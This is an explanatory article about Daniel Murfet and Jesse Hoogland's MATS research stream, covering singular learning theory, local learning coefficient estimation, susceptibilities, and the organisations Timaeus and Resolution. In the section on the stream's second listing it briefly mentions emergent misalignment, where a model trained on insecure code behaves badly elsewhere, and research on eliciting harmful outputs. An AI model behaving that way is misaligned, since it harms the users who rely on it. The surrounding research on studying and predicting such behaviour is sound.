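# Daniel Murfet's MATS stream on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

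## How the stream was set up, and who took part

Daniel Murfet's MATS stream was a small research group in the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program (MATS), a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. A stream is the group of scholars in a cohort who work with one mentor or mentoring team. Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, ran this one with Jesse Hoogland, who heads the non-profit Timaeus, and they began mentoring in January 2024. The stream studied singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of how certain models learn from data, and what it might reveal about the inside of a neural network as it trains. MATS later advertised the stream again in a rather different form.

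A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters; a large language model has billions. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives low probability to the words that come next. Training usually starts from random parameters and lowers the loss in small steps. If w is the full list of parameters and L(w) is the loss, the simplest kind of step replaces w with w − η∇L(w). The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step moves a short distance, set by η, in the opposite direction. After enough steps the network may be able to translate or write code, but nobody has written down how it does so. Interpretability researchers try to work that out, and most of them start from a finished network and reason backwards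 from its parameters to the procedure it carries out.

Proponents of developmental interpretability want to watch a network's structure form during training, much as a biologist might study an embryo to understand the adult animal. They guessed that networks acquire much of their important structure in phase transitions, which are fairly abrupt changes like the freezing of water. If so, a method for spotting the transitions might reveal a worrying ability as it forms, while there is still time to change the training. In *Developmental Interpretability*, the MATS page that advertised the first stream, the mentors said they hoped eventually to prevent "the formation of dangerous capabilities and harmful values".

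That was a long way off in 2023, and the premise itself was unsettled. In SLT, a phase transition is a shift in the posterior, a probability distribution over parameters that favours those with low loss on the data. With more data, the posterior moves from one region of parameters to another. A sudden drop in the loss is easy to see on a graph but doesn't establish such a shift, since it can happen simply because several parts of a network have to improve together before any of them helps. By late 2023 researchers had evidence of these transitions in toy models. Timaeus conceded at its launch that nobody yet knew how common they were in real networks, or whether they made a good target for alignment work, so people who joined the stream that winter were helping to test the premise.

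### Hoogland, Murfet and Timaeus

Hoogland has a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and had co-founded a health-technology start-up before he turned to AI safety. He had been a MATS scholar himself, in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI in the winter 2022-23 cohort. According to his MATS alumni profile, this was when he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped to organise a conference on SLT and alignment and another on developmental interpretability, and the research agenda came out of these.

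MATS credits Hoogland with developing that agenda, while Timaeus said at its launch that Murfet had established it. Both could be true if Murfet supplied most of the mathematics and Hoogland did most of the organising, but that is a guess. The University of Melbourne staff page *Dr Daniel Murfet* lists his research interests as mathematical logic, algebraic geometry and topological field theories. Algebraic geometry studies the shapes that systems of equations define, including the points where a shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. Watanabe built SLT on it because the sets of equally good parameters in a neural network have points like that.

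Timaeus went public in October 2023 as a remote-first organisation. It later reported starting with four people and $145,000. Nearly all of that money corresponds to a $142,000 grant whose lead donors included Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS. Hubinger also became an adviser to Timaeus. Hubinger and Kidd had therefore both helped Hoogland start Timaeus by the time he returned to MATS as a mentor, less than a year after his own time there.

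### The first stream, winter 2023-24

To apply, candidates spent about ten hours on a small open problem in developmental interpretability and wrote up their progress in a shared document. The mentors capped the time at sixteen hours for fairness. They pointed applicants to example notebooks in a public code repository, a list of project ideas, and a channel for open problems on the field's Discord server. Applicants could copy wholesale from the examples. They did not have to solve the problem, and the mentors said they did not expect much progress. The format came from Neel Nanda, who ran a larger MATS stream on mechanistic interpretability (the reverse-engineering of finished networks). Applicants to both streams could submit the same work to each if it was relevant.

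The mentors listed many fields that suit the subject, from algebraic geometry and statistical physics to programming language theory and developmental biology, but they required none of these, and applicants did not need to know any SLT. MATS told applicants that the mentors were prioritising a software background, meaning familiarity with PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, and the ability to get experiments running quickly without help. This is a little surprising for a stream built on some of the more difficult mathematics in AI safety. Presumably Murfet's group in Melbourne already had the mathematicians and was short of people who could test their ideas on actual networks. A ten-hour exercise with borrowed code is a sensible way to find such people.

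Mentoring ran remotely through Discord. Scholars met Murfet once a week as a group. They had more regular one-to-one contact with Hoogland and the other people on their project, so most of the close supervision must have come from them. The scholars of that cohort mostly lived and worked together at Lighthaven, a converted inn in Berkeley. Hoogland gave one of the cohort's twelve guest seminars.

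The research phase ran for ten weeks, from 8 January to 15 March 2024. MATS had 429 applicants and accepted 63, about 15%. Individual mentors accepted anything from 2.6% to 33% of theirs, and there is no public figure for Murfet and Hoogland, who were two of the sixteen first-time mentors. Whatever their stream, scholars could expect much the same program around the research:

- a grant of $30 an hour from a separate charity, AI Safety Support, for those who completed the program
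- weekly discussions of AI strategy, for the first seven weeks
- regular check-ins with a research manager, a member of MATS staff who followed the project and reported to the mentor
- a written research plan at the halfway point, with an account of which risk the project addressed and how
- a ten-minute talk at a closing symposium

After that, 50 scholars applied for an extension phase from April to July, and MATS accepted 36. MATS later surveyed the extension and found that 75% of scholars had published their results in some form, counting blog posts and code as well as papers.

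MATS also asked scholars to rate the program. Their average likelihood of recommending it was 9.2 out of 10, and their average rating for mentorship was 8.1. These averages cover the whole cohort and give more weight to larger groups, such as Nanda's ten scholars in the research phase, so they are very little evidence about this stream. Scholars' experiences also varied widely. One praised a mentor who read daily updates and sent ideas several times a week, while another had a remote mentor who, towards the end, met for 20 to 30 minutes a week and gave almost no help with the project. MATS published both comments without naming the mentors. Scholars in a remote stream with a weekly group meeting could have had either kind of experience, and no rating of this stream is public.

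### The second listing

Murfet had left the university by the time MATS advertised the stream again. The biography in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* dates the move to early 2025, when Murfet became director of research at Timaeus. The stream's listing, MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, gives the San Francisco Bay Area as Murfet's new base. The move also changed the supervision, giving scholars more time with Murfet than in the first stream and a fixed minimum of individual time. Both mentors would meet the team every week, and each scholar would meet one-to-one with at least one of them every other week. Scholars would typically work with two to four other people in a team led by one of the mentors, and could arrange extra calls with colleagues to write or debug code together.

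The stated entry requirements were also higher. The mentors now looked by default for publications as evidence of research ability. Applicants for experimental projects needed previous research experience, in any field, and engineering skill at about the level of ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers. Applicants for theoretical projects needed research experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. SLT was still not a prerequisite, though anyone who passed the first round had to do some background reading. The later description does not mention the earlier approach, in which someone new to the field could borrow a notebook and show what they could do in a weekend.

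Phase transitions had dropped out of the description too. In their place MATS listed three measuring tools. Local learning coefficients are numbers for how complex a trained solution is. Susceptibilities measure how parts of a model respond to a slight shift in the data, and Bayesian influence functions estimate how individual training examples affect a model's predictions. The mentors proposed to use these on a wider set of problems:

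- how models acquire structure over training, which is the original developmental question
- which internal structures are responsible for a model's ability to generalise
- unlearning, the targeted removal of knowledge from a trained model
- emergent misalignment, in which a model that developers train on insecure code starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations; the mentors wanted to predict what fraction of harmful code is enough to cause it
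- elicitation, here the design of changes to the data that bring out harmful outputs

The stream also allowed for pure theory, such as a proof that the sampling methods behind the tools converge to the right answer. The emphasis had changed since 2023, when the mentors were asking whether a certain kind of event happens in training. By 2025 they had a set of tools and were looking for ways to use them.

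This second version of the stream was most likely for winter 2026. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* lists Murfet and Hoogland as confirmed mentors for that program, and MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives its provisional dates as 5 January to 27 March. However, MATS's page for theoretical research still carried the same description of the stream when it already had the dates for autumn 2026, 28 September to 4 December. That could mean another round of the stream, or just outdated text. No source found confirms that Murfet and Hoogland took on any scholars in either cohort, and the list of confirmed mentors shows only that they planned to.

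### Who took part

Garrett Baker is the only scholar in the stream on record by name. Baker's résumé lists a position as MATS scholar under Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland from January 2024 "to present". This is Baker's own statement, but the date matches the start of the research phase, and Baker would be unlikely to name Murfet as a referee if the claim were false.

Baker had already spent the summer of 2022 at MATS under another mentor, John Wentworth, and had since worked as an independent alignment researcher. The education section of Baker's résumé lists no degree, only textbooks, including Watanabe's book on SLT (still in progress at the time), and online courses, including the 2023 lecture series on SLT and alignment that Murfet helped to teach. Baker had also co-written a paper on how well AI oversight carries over to tasks that are hard to measure, had published two essays on SLT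 and brain emulation, and could program in PyTorch. This background was close to what the first listing described. Baker later worked with the mentors on susceptibilities.

The number of other scholars in the stream is unknown. The cohort had around three scholars for every mentor, but they were distributed so unevenly that the average doesn't indicate the size of any one stream. MATS lists papers that came out of the program on its page for the cohort, and neither Murfet nor Hoogland is an author of any of them. One, on using degeneracy in the loss landscape to interpret networks, draws directly on SLT and has a MATS scholar, Cindy Wu, among its authors. (The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters, and degeneracy means that some parameters can change without affecting it.) The paper doesn't establish that Wu was in Murfet's stream. Its other authors include Lee Sharkey's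 colleagues at Apollo Research, a different safety organisation, but neither of this stream's mentors. SLT was widely discussed that winter, so an interest in it doesn't show which stream a scholar was in.

No source found places Elizabeth Donoway in Murfet's stream, although she has been a MATS fellow (the program's current term for a scholar) and later co-authored work with him. MATS lists her as a fellow on a paper about hidden tendencies in language models, which she wrote with Alex Cloud and Alexander Turner. Both have mentored at MATS, so the paper, if it indicates any stream, suggests she was in theirs.

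Timaeus's staff and collaborators can't be taken as a list of the stream's scholars either, because working with Timaeus was separate from being a MATS scholar. In its first progress report, Timaeus credited that winter's research to its own people, Murfet's group in Melbourne and several independent safety researchers. Baker had been an independent safety researcher until January, and some of the others may also have taken part in the stream.

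### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus grew quickly after the first stream, and by early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year. In June 2026 its leaders and members of the Alignment Team at the UK government's AI Security Institute founded a new non-profit, which they launched as Sequent and soon renamed Resolution. Murfet and Hoogland are on the founding team, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley and researchers in London and Melbourne.

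SLT is one of several bets at Resolution, alongside work on how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The founders think SLT may show when and how to intervene in training to change a model's behaviour, but that other research is needed to work out what the behaviour should be. They also plan to hand much of the routine research to AI systems, which is expensive. The funder Coefficient Giving has since awarded Resolution $160 million. Of this, $108 million is firm, and the rest depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The total is about 1,100 times what Timaeus started with, though Resolution is a much broader organisation.

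Resolution does not currently plan to recruit or develop early-career people who need substantial mentorship, and its founders admit that the new organisation may leave this group with fewer opportunities. Mentoring through MATS would not strictly break that policy, since MATS does the recruiting, but the policy makes another round of the stream look less likely than it did when Murfet and Hoogland signed up for winter 2026.

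## How the local learning coefficient is defined, estimated and tested

The first stream was organised around shifts in the posterior, which gives parameters w a probability density proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nL_n(w)). Here L_n(w) is the average loss of w on n training examples, and φ is the prior, the distribution over parameters before seeing any data. When n is large, small differences in loss have a large effect on this density. If one setting of the parameters has a loss 0.001 lower than another, then after 10,000 examples its exponential factor is larger by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

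That compares two single points, but a whole region's share of the posterior also depends on how many good parameters it contains. Classical statistics handles this easily for regular models, in which every parameter setting gives different predictions and the loss curves upwards in all directions from one best point. Neural networks are singular, meaning they break these conditions. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the output unchanged. The best parameters then form curves and surfaces, and the curvature at one point no longer determines how many good parameters lie nearby.

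### What the coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters around a minimum shrinks as the loss tolerance is tightened. Let w* be a local minimum of L, the loss averaged over the data distribution, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) scales like ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, and the exponent λ is the LLC. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) also describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time the allowed error is halved.

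If a model has one parameter w and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε when |w| is less than ε^(1/2), so the good parameters form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 long, so the flatter minimum's interval is ten times as long, and this ratio grows as ε falls.

A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, because each direction contributes 1/2. An unused direction contributes nothing. Steepness does not affect λ, since w² and 100w² both give 1/2. This is why Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against picturing the LLC as the width of a valley.

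The link to the posterior is the free energy of a region, which is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight before normalisation. Lower free energy means more probability. With n examples, only parameters within about 1/n of the minimum loss escape a heavy penalty, and their volume is roughly n^(−λ). Taking logarithms gives Watanabe's formula, without its smaller terms:

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

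The first term penalises error and the second penalises complexity. Suppose a model has one minimum shaped like w² and a simpler one shaped like w⁴, and the simpler one's loss is higher by 0.001. The simpler minimum has the lower free energy as long as 0.001n is less than ¼ log n, which holds until n is about 1,890. After that, the more accurate minimum has the lower free energy. This switch at a critical number of samples is a Bayesian phase transition.

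In this tiny model the change is gradual. At 250 samples the simpler region has about three times the weight of the accurate one, and at 10,000 the accurate one has about 2,200 times the weight of the simpler one. The critical number is approximate, because the formula leaves out terms that don't grow with n. A difference of 1 in those terms would move the switch by more than a thousand samples. In a large network the coefficients can differ by far more than 1/4, which makes the switch sharper.

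### The estimator and how it fails

Nobody can calculate the LLC exactly for most networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The estimator is

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

where E is an average over a posterior that stays close to w*, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly low loss counts. The formula works because parameters drawn from this posterior have an average excess loss of about λ/(nβ). With nβ = 1,000, the excess is 0.0005 for w² and 0.00025 for w⁴, and multiplying by 1,000 recovers 1/2 and 1/4. In practice there are four steps:

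1. Start at the trained parameters w* and add a penalty, (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², to keep the samples nearby.
2. Run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step replaces w with w − (h/2)[nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] plus random noise of variance h, where L_m is the loss on a small batch of data.
3. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

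If the step size h is too large, the estimate diverges. If it is too small, the chain hasn't spread out by the time it stops, and the estimate is too low. Furman and Lau warn that even a long, slow upward slope in the loss can mean a serious underestimate. If the penalty is too weak, the chain can move to a better solution elsewhere, which also lowers the estimate.

A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not a minimum, so the definition of λ doesn't apply there. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates stay stable with a strong enough penalty, but they have no theory that explains why.

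The inverse temperature β must also be chosen. Watanabe's theory sets β = 1/log n, so a million examples would give an nβ of about 72,000. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues used the batch size of 100 in the formula instead, which gives about 22, because a large nβ requires tiny steps and very long chains. But a smaller nβ lets the samples move further from w*, so the estimate describes the landscape at a coarser scale than the definition does.

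### Tests against known answers

Researchers mainly test the estimator on deep linear networks, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficient in 2024. These networks multiply the input by several matrices in a row, with nothing nonlinear in between. They can only compute what a single matrix could, but their loss landscapes are still complicated. Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and found that the SGLD estimates closely matched the formula. In a small nonlinear network, SGLD also gave results consistent with those of a slower sampler that corrects for numerical errors.

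In the first of these tests, Furman and Lau measured the LLC at a randomly chosen best solution, while Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions. They expected the two values to be close but didn't know whether they were. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by generating solutions whose own LLC they could compute. For the simplest solutions, where Aoyagi's formula is exact, they tested models with up to 100 million parameters. For more typical solutions, the exact calculation takes so much computation that they stopped at about 10,000 parameters.

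All five samplers tested were accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was accurate. The best sampler was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. It worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions correctly by complexity. However, it overestimated the LLC at typical solutions, where plain SGLD was accurate.

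Hitchcock and Hoogland then tried both samplers on a four-layer language model, whose true coefficients are unknown. Only the preconditioned version gave consistent curves over training. Plain SGLD could also return plausible but wrong estimates with no sign of error. The earlier transformer studies in this section used plain SGLD, so their results depend more on careful tuning and repeated runs than they would with the preconditioned version.

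No theorem explains why estimating the LLC with SGLD works. The usual convergence proofs for SGLD assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with the parameters. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this assumption fails with two or more layers. Researchers therefore have to rely on practical checks. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes first tuning the sampler on deep linear networks with known LLCs. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), the main check is still looking at a plot of the loss to see whether it has levelled off.

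### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues released the first version of their study in February 2024, during the stream's research phase. Murfet had the original idea for the method. They trained one transformer with about 3 million parameters to predict text, and another with about 50,000 to do linear regression from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC throughout training and used the plateaus in its curve to divide training into developmental stages. Then they looked for changes in what each model could do.

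| Model | Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts to use word position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads form that look at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
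| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many internal weights fall to zero |

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Induction heads are attention heads that use this information to continue a repeated pattern. For example, once the name "Dursley" has appeared in a text, they help the model complete it the next time. Each model also had a fifth stage, in which the researchers found no significant change.

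The stages were fairly reproducible. The first four stages appeared in all five training runs of the language model, and all five stages appeared in every run of the regression model. Standard measures of curvature found only one of the regression model's four boundaries. However, the boundaries depend on how much one smooths the curve and how flat a plateau has to be. The researchers also drew the boundaries first and then searched many measurements for changes at those points, so some of the agreement may come from the search. They did not show that a change in the LLC causes a change in behaviour, or the reverse.

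Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied individual components of the same kind of language model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Their weight-refined LLC varies only the parameters of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the others fixed. Their data-refined LLC measures the loss on a different set of data. They could combine the two to measure, for example, how complex a head is with respect to computer code.

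Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training, and the groups matched the heads' functions. Heads with simple functions, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with low values, and in the second layer the heads that had memorised more phrases ended with higher ones. Two induction heads had almost the same value on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. The team predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then switched off each head in turn, and the examples on which performance dropped most without this head tended to involve punctuation and syntax. This is better evidence than an interpretation matched to the measurement afterwards, because the measurement came first and a separate experiment could have contradicted the prediction. However, the result covers only one pair of heads in a very small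 model, and the team trusts the order of its LLC estimates more than their values.

### Larger models

The order of LLC estimates seems to be informative in larger models too. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs for the open Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that models with higher estimates tend to be harder to compress. Theory predicts this, though it doesn't show whether an individual estimate is correct.

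A November 2026 study, Ji, Wang and Sun's *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, is less favorable to the theory. They tested the billion-parameter Pythia model on closing nested brackets correctly. They removed and altered parts of the network to identify which components do the task, and found 26 of 144. They then compared this result with the local geometry at 154 checkpoints.

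With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A penalty strong enough to keep the samples local left an estimate that reflected only the penalty. Ji and colleagues therefore confined their samples to a region where the predictions barely change. The loss there was almost perfectly quadratic, and at a representative setting the next term in its expansion contributed only 0.032% of the estimate. The estimate also kept rising as they increased the inverse temperature, although under SLT it should settle at λ.

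The LLC estimates carried some information about function. At the final checkpoint, components with higher estimates tended to cause more damage when removed, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Over training, changes in the estimates for the 26 bracket components were almost uncorrelated with changes in their importance (0.09).

Oddly, measurements from SGLD samples that strayed too far tracked the model's learning of one useful quantity, the distance to the last unclosed bracket, while none of the properly local measurements did. The measurements from stray samples may reflect something real about a network, but it would not be the quantity in the definition. This was one model on one artificial task, so it doesn't overturn the results in small transformers, but it means that an LLC estimate for a large model should come with evidence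 of how far the samples moved.

### Skalse's criticism and the replies

In November 2023, seven weeks before the stream began, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse thought that the most important thing to understand about neural networks is why they do well on data they haven't seen (generalisation), and that SLT does little to explain this. The theory links a low LLC to good generalisation for a Bayesian learner, but Skalse called this "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because the result holds relative to the assumptions built into the model. If the model is badly designed, a silly answer can have a low LLC, and Skalse gave an example with polynomials.

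Furman and Lau later built an even simpler example. Their model computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has an LLC of 1/16 and f₁ has an LLC of 1/2, so by this measure the random table is simpler. They consider the example contrived, since the parameters of a real network work more like source code than like a setting that blends two fixed functions. They may well be right, but SLT doesn't prove this claim about neural networks.

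In the discussion, one defender of SLT argued that it comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks actually do so on natural data. Skalse agreed and said this was exactly his criticism. The defender also accepted that introductory posts by Hoogland and Liam Carroll could give readers the wrong impression, and now valued SLT as a way to understand phase transitions and emergent structure. Carroll thought that low LLC and ordinary simplicity probably go together in practice, and Skalse agreed.

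Skalse preferred to study the map from parameters to functions directly. Patrick Foré replied in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that this is also a theory of learning in singular models, so it could count as part of SLT. That seems fair, but it only settles what to call the work and doesn't answer Skalse's complaint about the existing theorems.

Another objection is that neural networks don't learn by Bayesian inference. SLT's transitions come from adding data, whereas gradient descent moves a single set of parameters, often over a fixed dataset. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) address this in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, a study of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later starts to generalise. They use the LLC to determine which of the two solutions the posterior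 favours, and in their small networks it favours the one that generalises. They treat when gradient descent reaches that solution as a separate question about training dynamics, which they study by experiment.

The LLC estimator uses a posterior only to probe the loss landscape around a checkpoint, so it doesn't assume that gradient descent is Bayesian. Calling a change during training a phase transition does require some link between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work by Murfet's group in which very small networks went through sudden transitions under both, but they write that the general connection "remains to be understood". They also expected changes in larger models to be more gradual.

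This is probably why Timaeus came to talk about developmental stages instead, a term Carroll's 2024 post on the transformer study already uses. Calling these periods stages is a weaker claim and fits the data better. The standard example of a Bayesian transition goes from a simpler solution to a more complex and accurate one, but in both transformers the estimated LLC fell during some stages. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, so these stages are compatible with SLT, but no full theory of them exists.

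A later essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, gives reasons to doubt that SLT's formulas would describe real networks even if they did learn by Bayesian inference. The formulas require exact singularities and vastly more examples than parameters. For a loss of w⁴ + 0.0001w², for example, λ is strictly 1/2, because the w² term dominates very close to zero. But it dominates only when ε is below about 10⁻⁸, so with far fewer than 100 million examples the minimum behaves as if λ were 1/4. A large network may have directions at every scale between flat and steep, in which case the estimate keeps changing with the temperature. Ji and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia.

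The essay is nevertheless enthusiastic about the experiments, including those from Timaeus. It proposes treating the measured quantities as physicists treat heat capacity or susceptibility, as responses of a system that one can study at any temperature, whether or not a singularity underlies them.

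## Garrett Baker's project and the measurement of susceptibilities

Baker received $17,500 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on reducing existential risks, to use SLT to explain and control how machine-learning systems develop values. In the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list the grant as a three-month stipend for a MATS extension, awarded in March 2024. Baker therefore most likely stayed on after the research phase. The fund also gave $40,000 to Zach Furman for research in Murfet's Melbourne group and $100,000 towards pay at Timaeus.

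Baker had already set out the reasoning in an essay, *My hopes for alignment*. Brains and AI systems both learn, so a good enough theory of learning might relate the values they acquire and bound how far those values can differ. A theorem that bounded the difference between a human brain's values and an AI's would guarantee alignment. Baker hoped that whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, would supply the facts about the human brain.

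The essay also lists many doubts. SLT had little to offer on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), which Baker thought closer to how brains learn. A guarantee might also fail once a system began to reflect on its own thinking and influence its own training. Baker had stopped following SLT for some months after a project produced estimates too noisy to use, and returned when two other researchers confirmed some of SLT's predictions in a small network that does modular addition. In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, a written dialogue with Baker, kave called the plans ambitious, which seems fair.

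Baker's next documented work on SLT was much narrower. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025), co-written with both of the stream's mentors, Murfet and Hoogland, measured how the parts of a small language model respond to changes in its data. It came out in April 2025, about a year after the research phase ended. All four authors give Timaeus as their affiliation, and they thank three funders but not MATS. The paper may well have grown out of Baker's project in the stream, but no source found links it to MATS. Its subject is also far from human values, although anyone who wanted to explain how values develop would probably need measurements of this kind.

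### From a derivative to a covariance

The measurement comes from physics, where the magnetic susceptibility of a material is the rate at which its magnetisation changes as an external field grows. In a neural network, the training data takes the place of the field. Replacing a small fraction h of the training data with other data, such as legal text, changes the loss from L(w) to L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The posterior then shifts towards parameters that do well on the new data.

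Now take any quantity φ(w) that depends on the parameters, which physicists call an observable. (In the last section φ was the prior.) Its posterior average ⟨φ⟩ moves when the posterior does, and the susceptibility χ is the rate at which it moves:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

The shift multiplies the weight of each w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), which for small h is about 1 − nβhΔL(w). Dividing by the new total weight gives

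⟨φ⟩ₕ ≈ (⟨φ⟩ − nβh⟨φΔL⟩) / (1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩) ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, so χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL]. Because this covariance involves only the original posterior, researchers can estimate the effect of new data without training on it. They draw samples around the trained model with SGLD and record φ and ΔL at each one.

Suppose four samples have φ = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and loss differences of 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. The loss differences average zero, so the covariance is the average product, (0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 − 1.6)/4 = −0.35. The susceptibility is therefore +0.35. The samples with high φ do better on the new data, so more of that data raises the average of φ.

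A derivative predicts accurately only for small changes. If these four samples were the whole posterior and nβ were 30, replacing 1% of the data would raise the average of φ from 2.5 to 2.605. This matches the prediction from the susceptibility to three decimal places. If 10% were replaced, the prediction would be 3.55 and the true average 3.36. At 20%, the prediction would be 4.6, which is impossible because no sample has a φ above 4.

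### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues worked with the 3-million-parameter language model from the developmental-stages study, which has two layers of eight attention heads each and no feedforward layers. For each head, the observable was the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. The average of this observable is proportional to the head's weight-refined LLC, which measures its complexity, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the head's complexity changes as the data shifts.

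The new data can be as little as one token in one context, which gives a separate susceptibility for each token and head. The team subtracts each head's average and then interprets the sign. If it is negative, changes to the head that damage the model overall also tend to make the token less likely, so the head presumably helps to predict it. The team calls this expression. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely, which they call suppression.

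They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of a range of datasets, including code, patents, court opinions and mathematics problems. They put the susceptibilities into a response matrix for each layer, with a row for each token and a column for each head. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation.

The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and separated the beginnings of words from their endings, which the team interpreted as the model having learned to divide text into words. Some of the uniformity may come from the estimator, because every head's value for a given token includes the same quantity (the average amount by which the token's loss exceeds the overall loss when all the weights vary) multiplied by a number specific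 to the head.

The main result is that the second component separated the induction circuit from the other heads, though it accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The circuit combines previous-token heads in the first layer with induction heads in the second. In the "Dursley" example, suppose the tokens are "Durs" and "ley". A previous-token head records at "ley" that the token before it was "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, an induction head uses that record to attend to "ley" and makes it the likely continuation.

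Earlier work had identified two previous-token heads and two induction heads in this model. All four had positive weights in the second component, as did a head that attends to the current token, and the remaining eleven had negative weights. The same division appeared in all four copies of the model, trained from different random starting points. The analysis used no labels for the heads, so the division is good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about function. However, the team needed the earlier labels to recognise the induction circuit, and they counted the current-token head as part of it, although the textbook description includes only the other two types. The third component was somewhat related to heads that match brackets, but the pattern was less clear.

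The susceptibilities also had very little correlation with a token's loss, or with the change in loss after switching a head off, so they capture information that these familiar measures don't. They take a lot of compute because each head needs its own samples. The token-level measurements for the four small models took about 800 hours of A100 GPU time. Measuring a single checkpoint of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model cost around $5,000.

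### Watching the structure form

If susceptibilities can pick out a finished circuit, they might also show it forming, which was the original aim of developmental interpretability. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) represented each token by 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and plotted the tokens with UMAP, which draws a map of high-dimensional data while trying to keep neighbouring points together. They made maps at several checkpoints and coloured the tokens by type.

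The result is a long, thin shape that they call the rainbow serpent. At 9,000 training steps, the colours are still mostly mixed along its width. By 17,500 steps, the shape is thicker, and the tokens that continue a repeated sequence have moved to one side. Over the same period, the second principal component's share of those tokens' variance rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. The timing agrees well with the stage in which the earlier study found induction heads forming.

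The map also had an unexpected feature, a "spacing fin" made up of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. These tokens separated from the main body during training and later rejoined it. The further out a token is on the fin, the more spaces tend to come before it, in some cases hundreds. The fin shows that the heads respond differently to long runs of spaces. One plausible reason, suggested by Wang and colleagues, is that the model develops a way of counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they can't yet explain how it would work. The fin may also depend on their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which produces an unusually large number of separate spaces.

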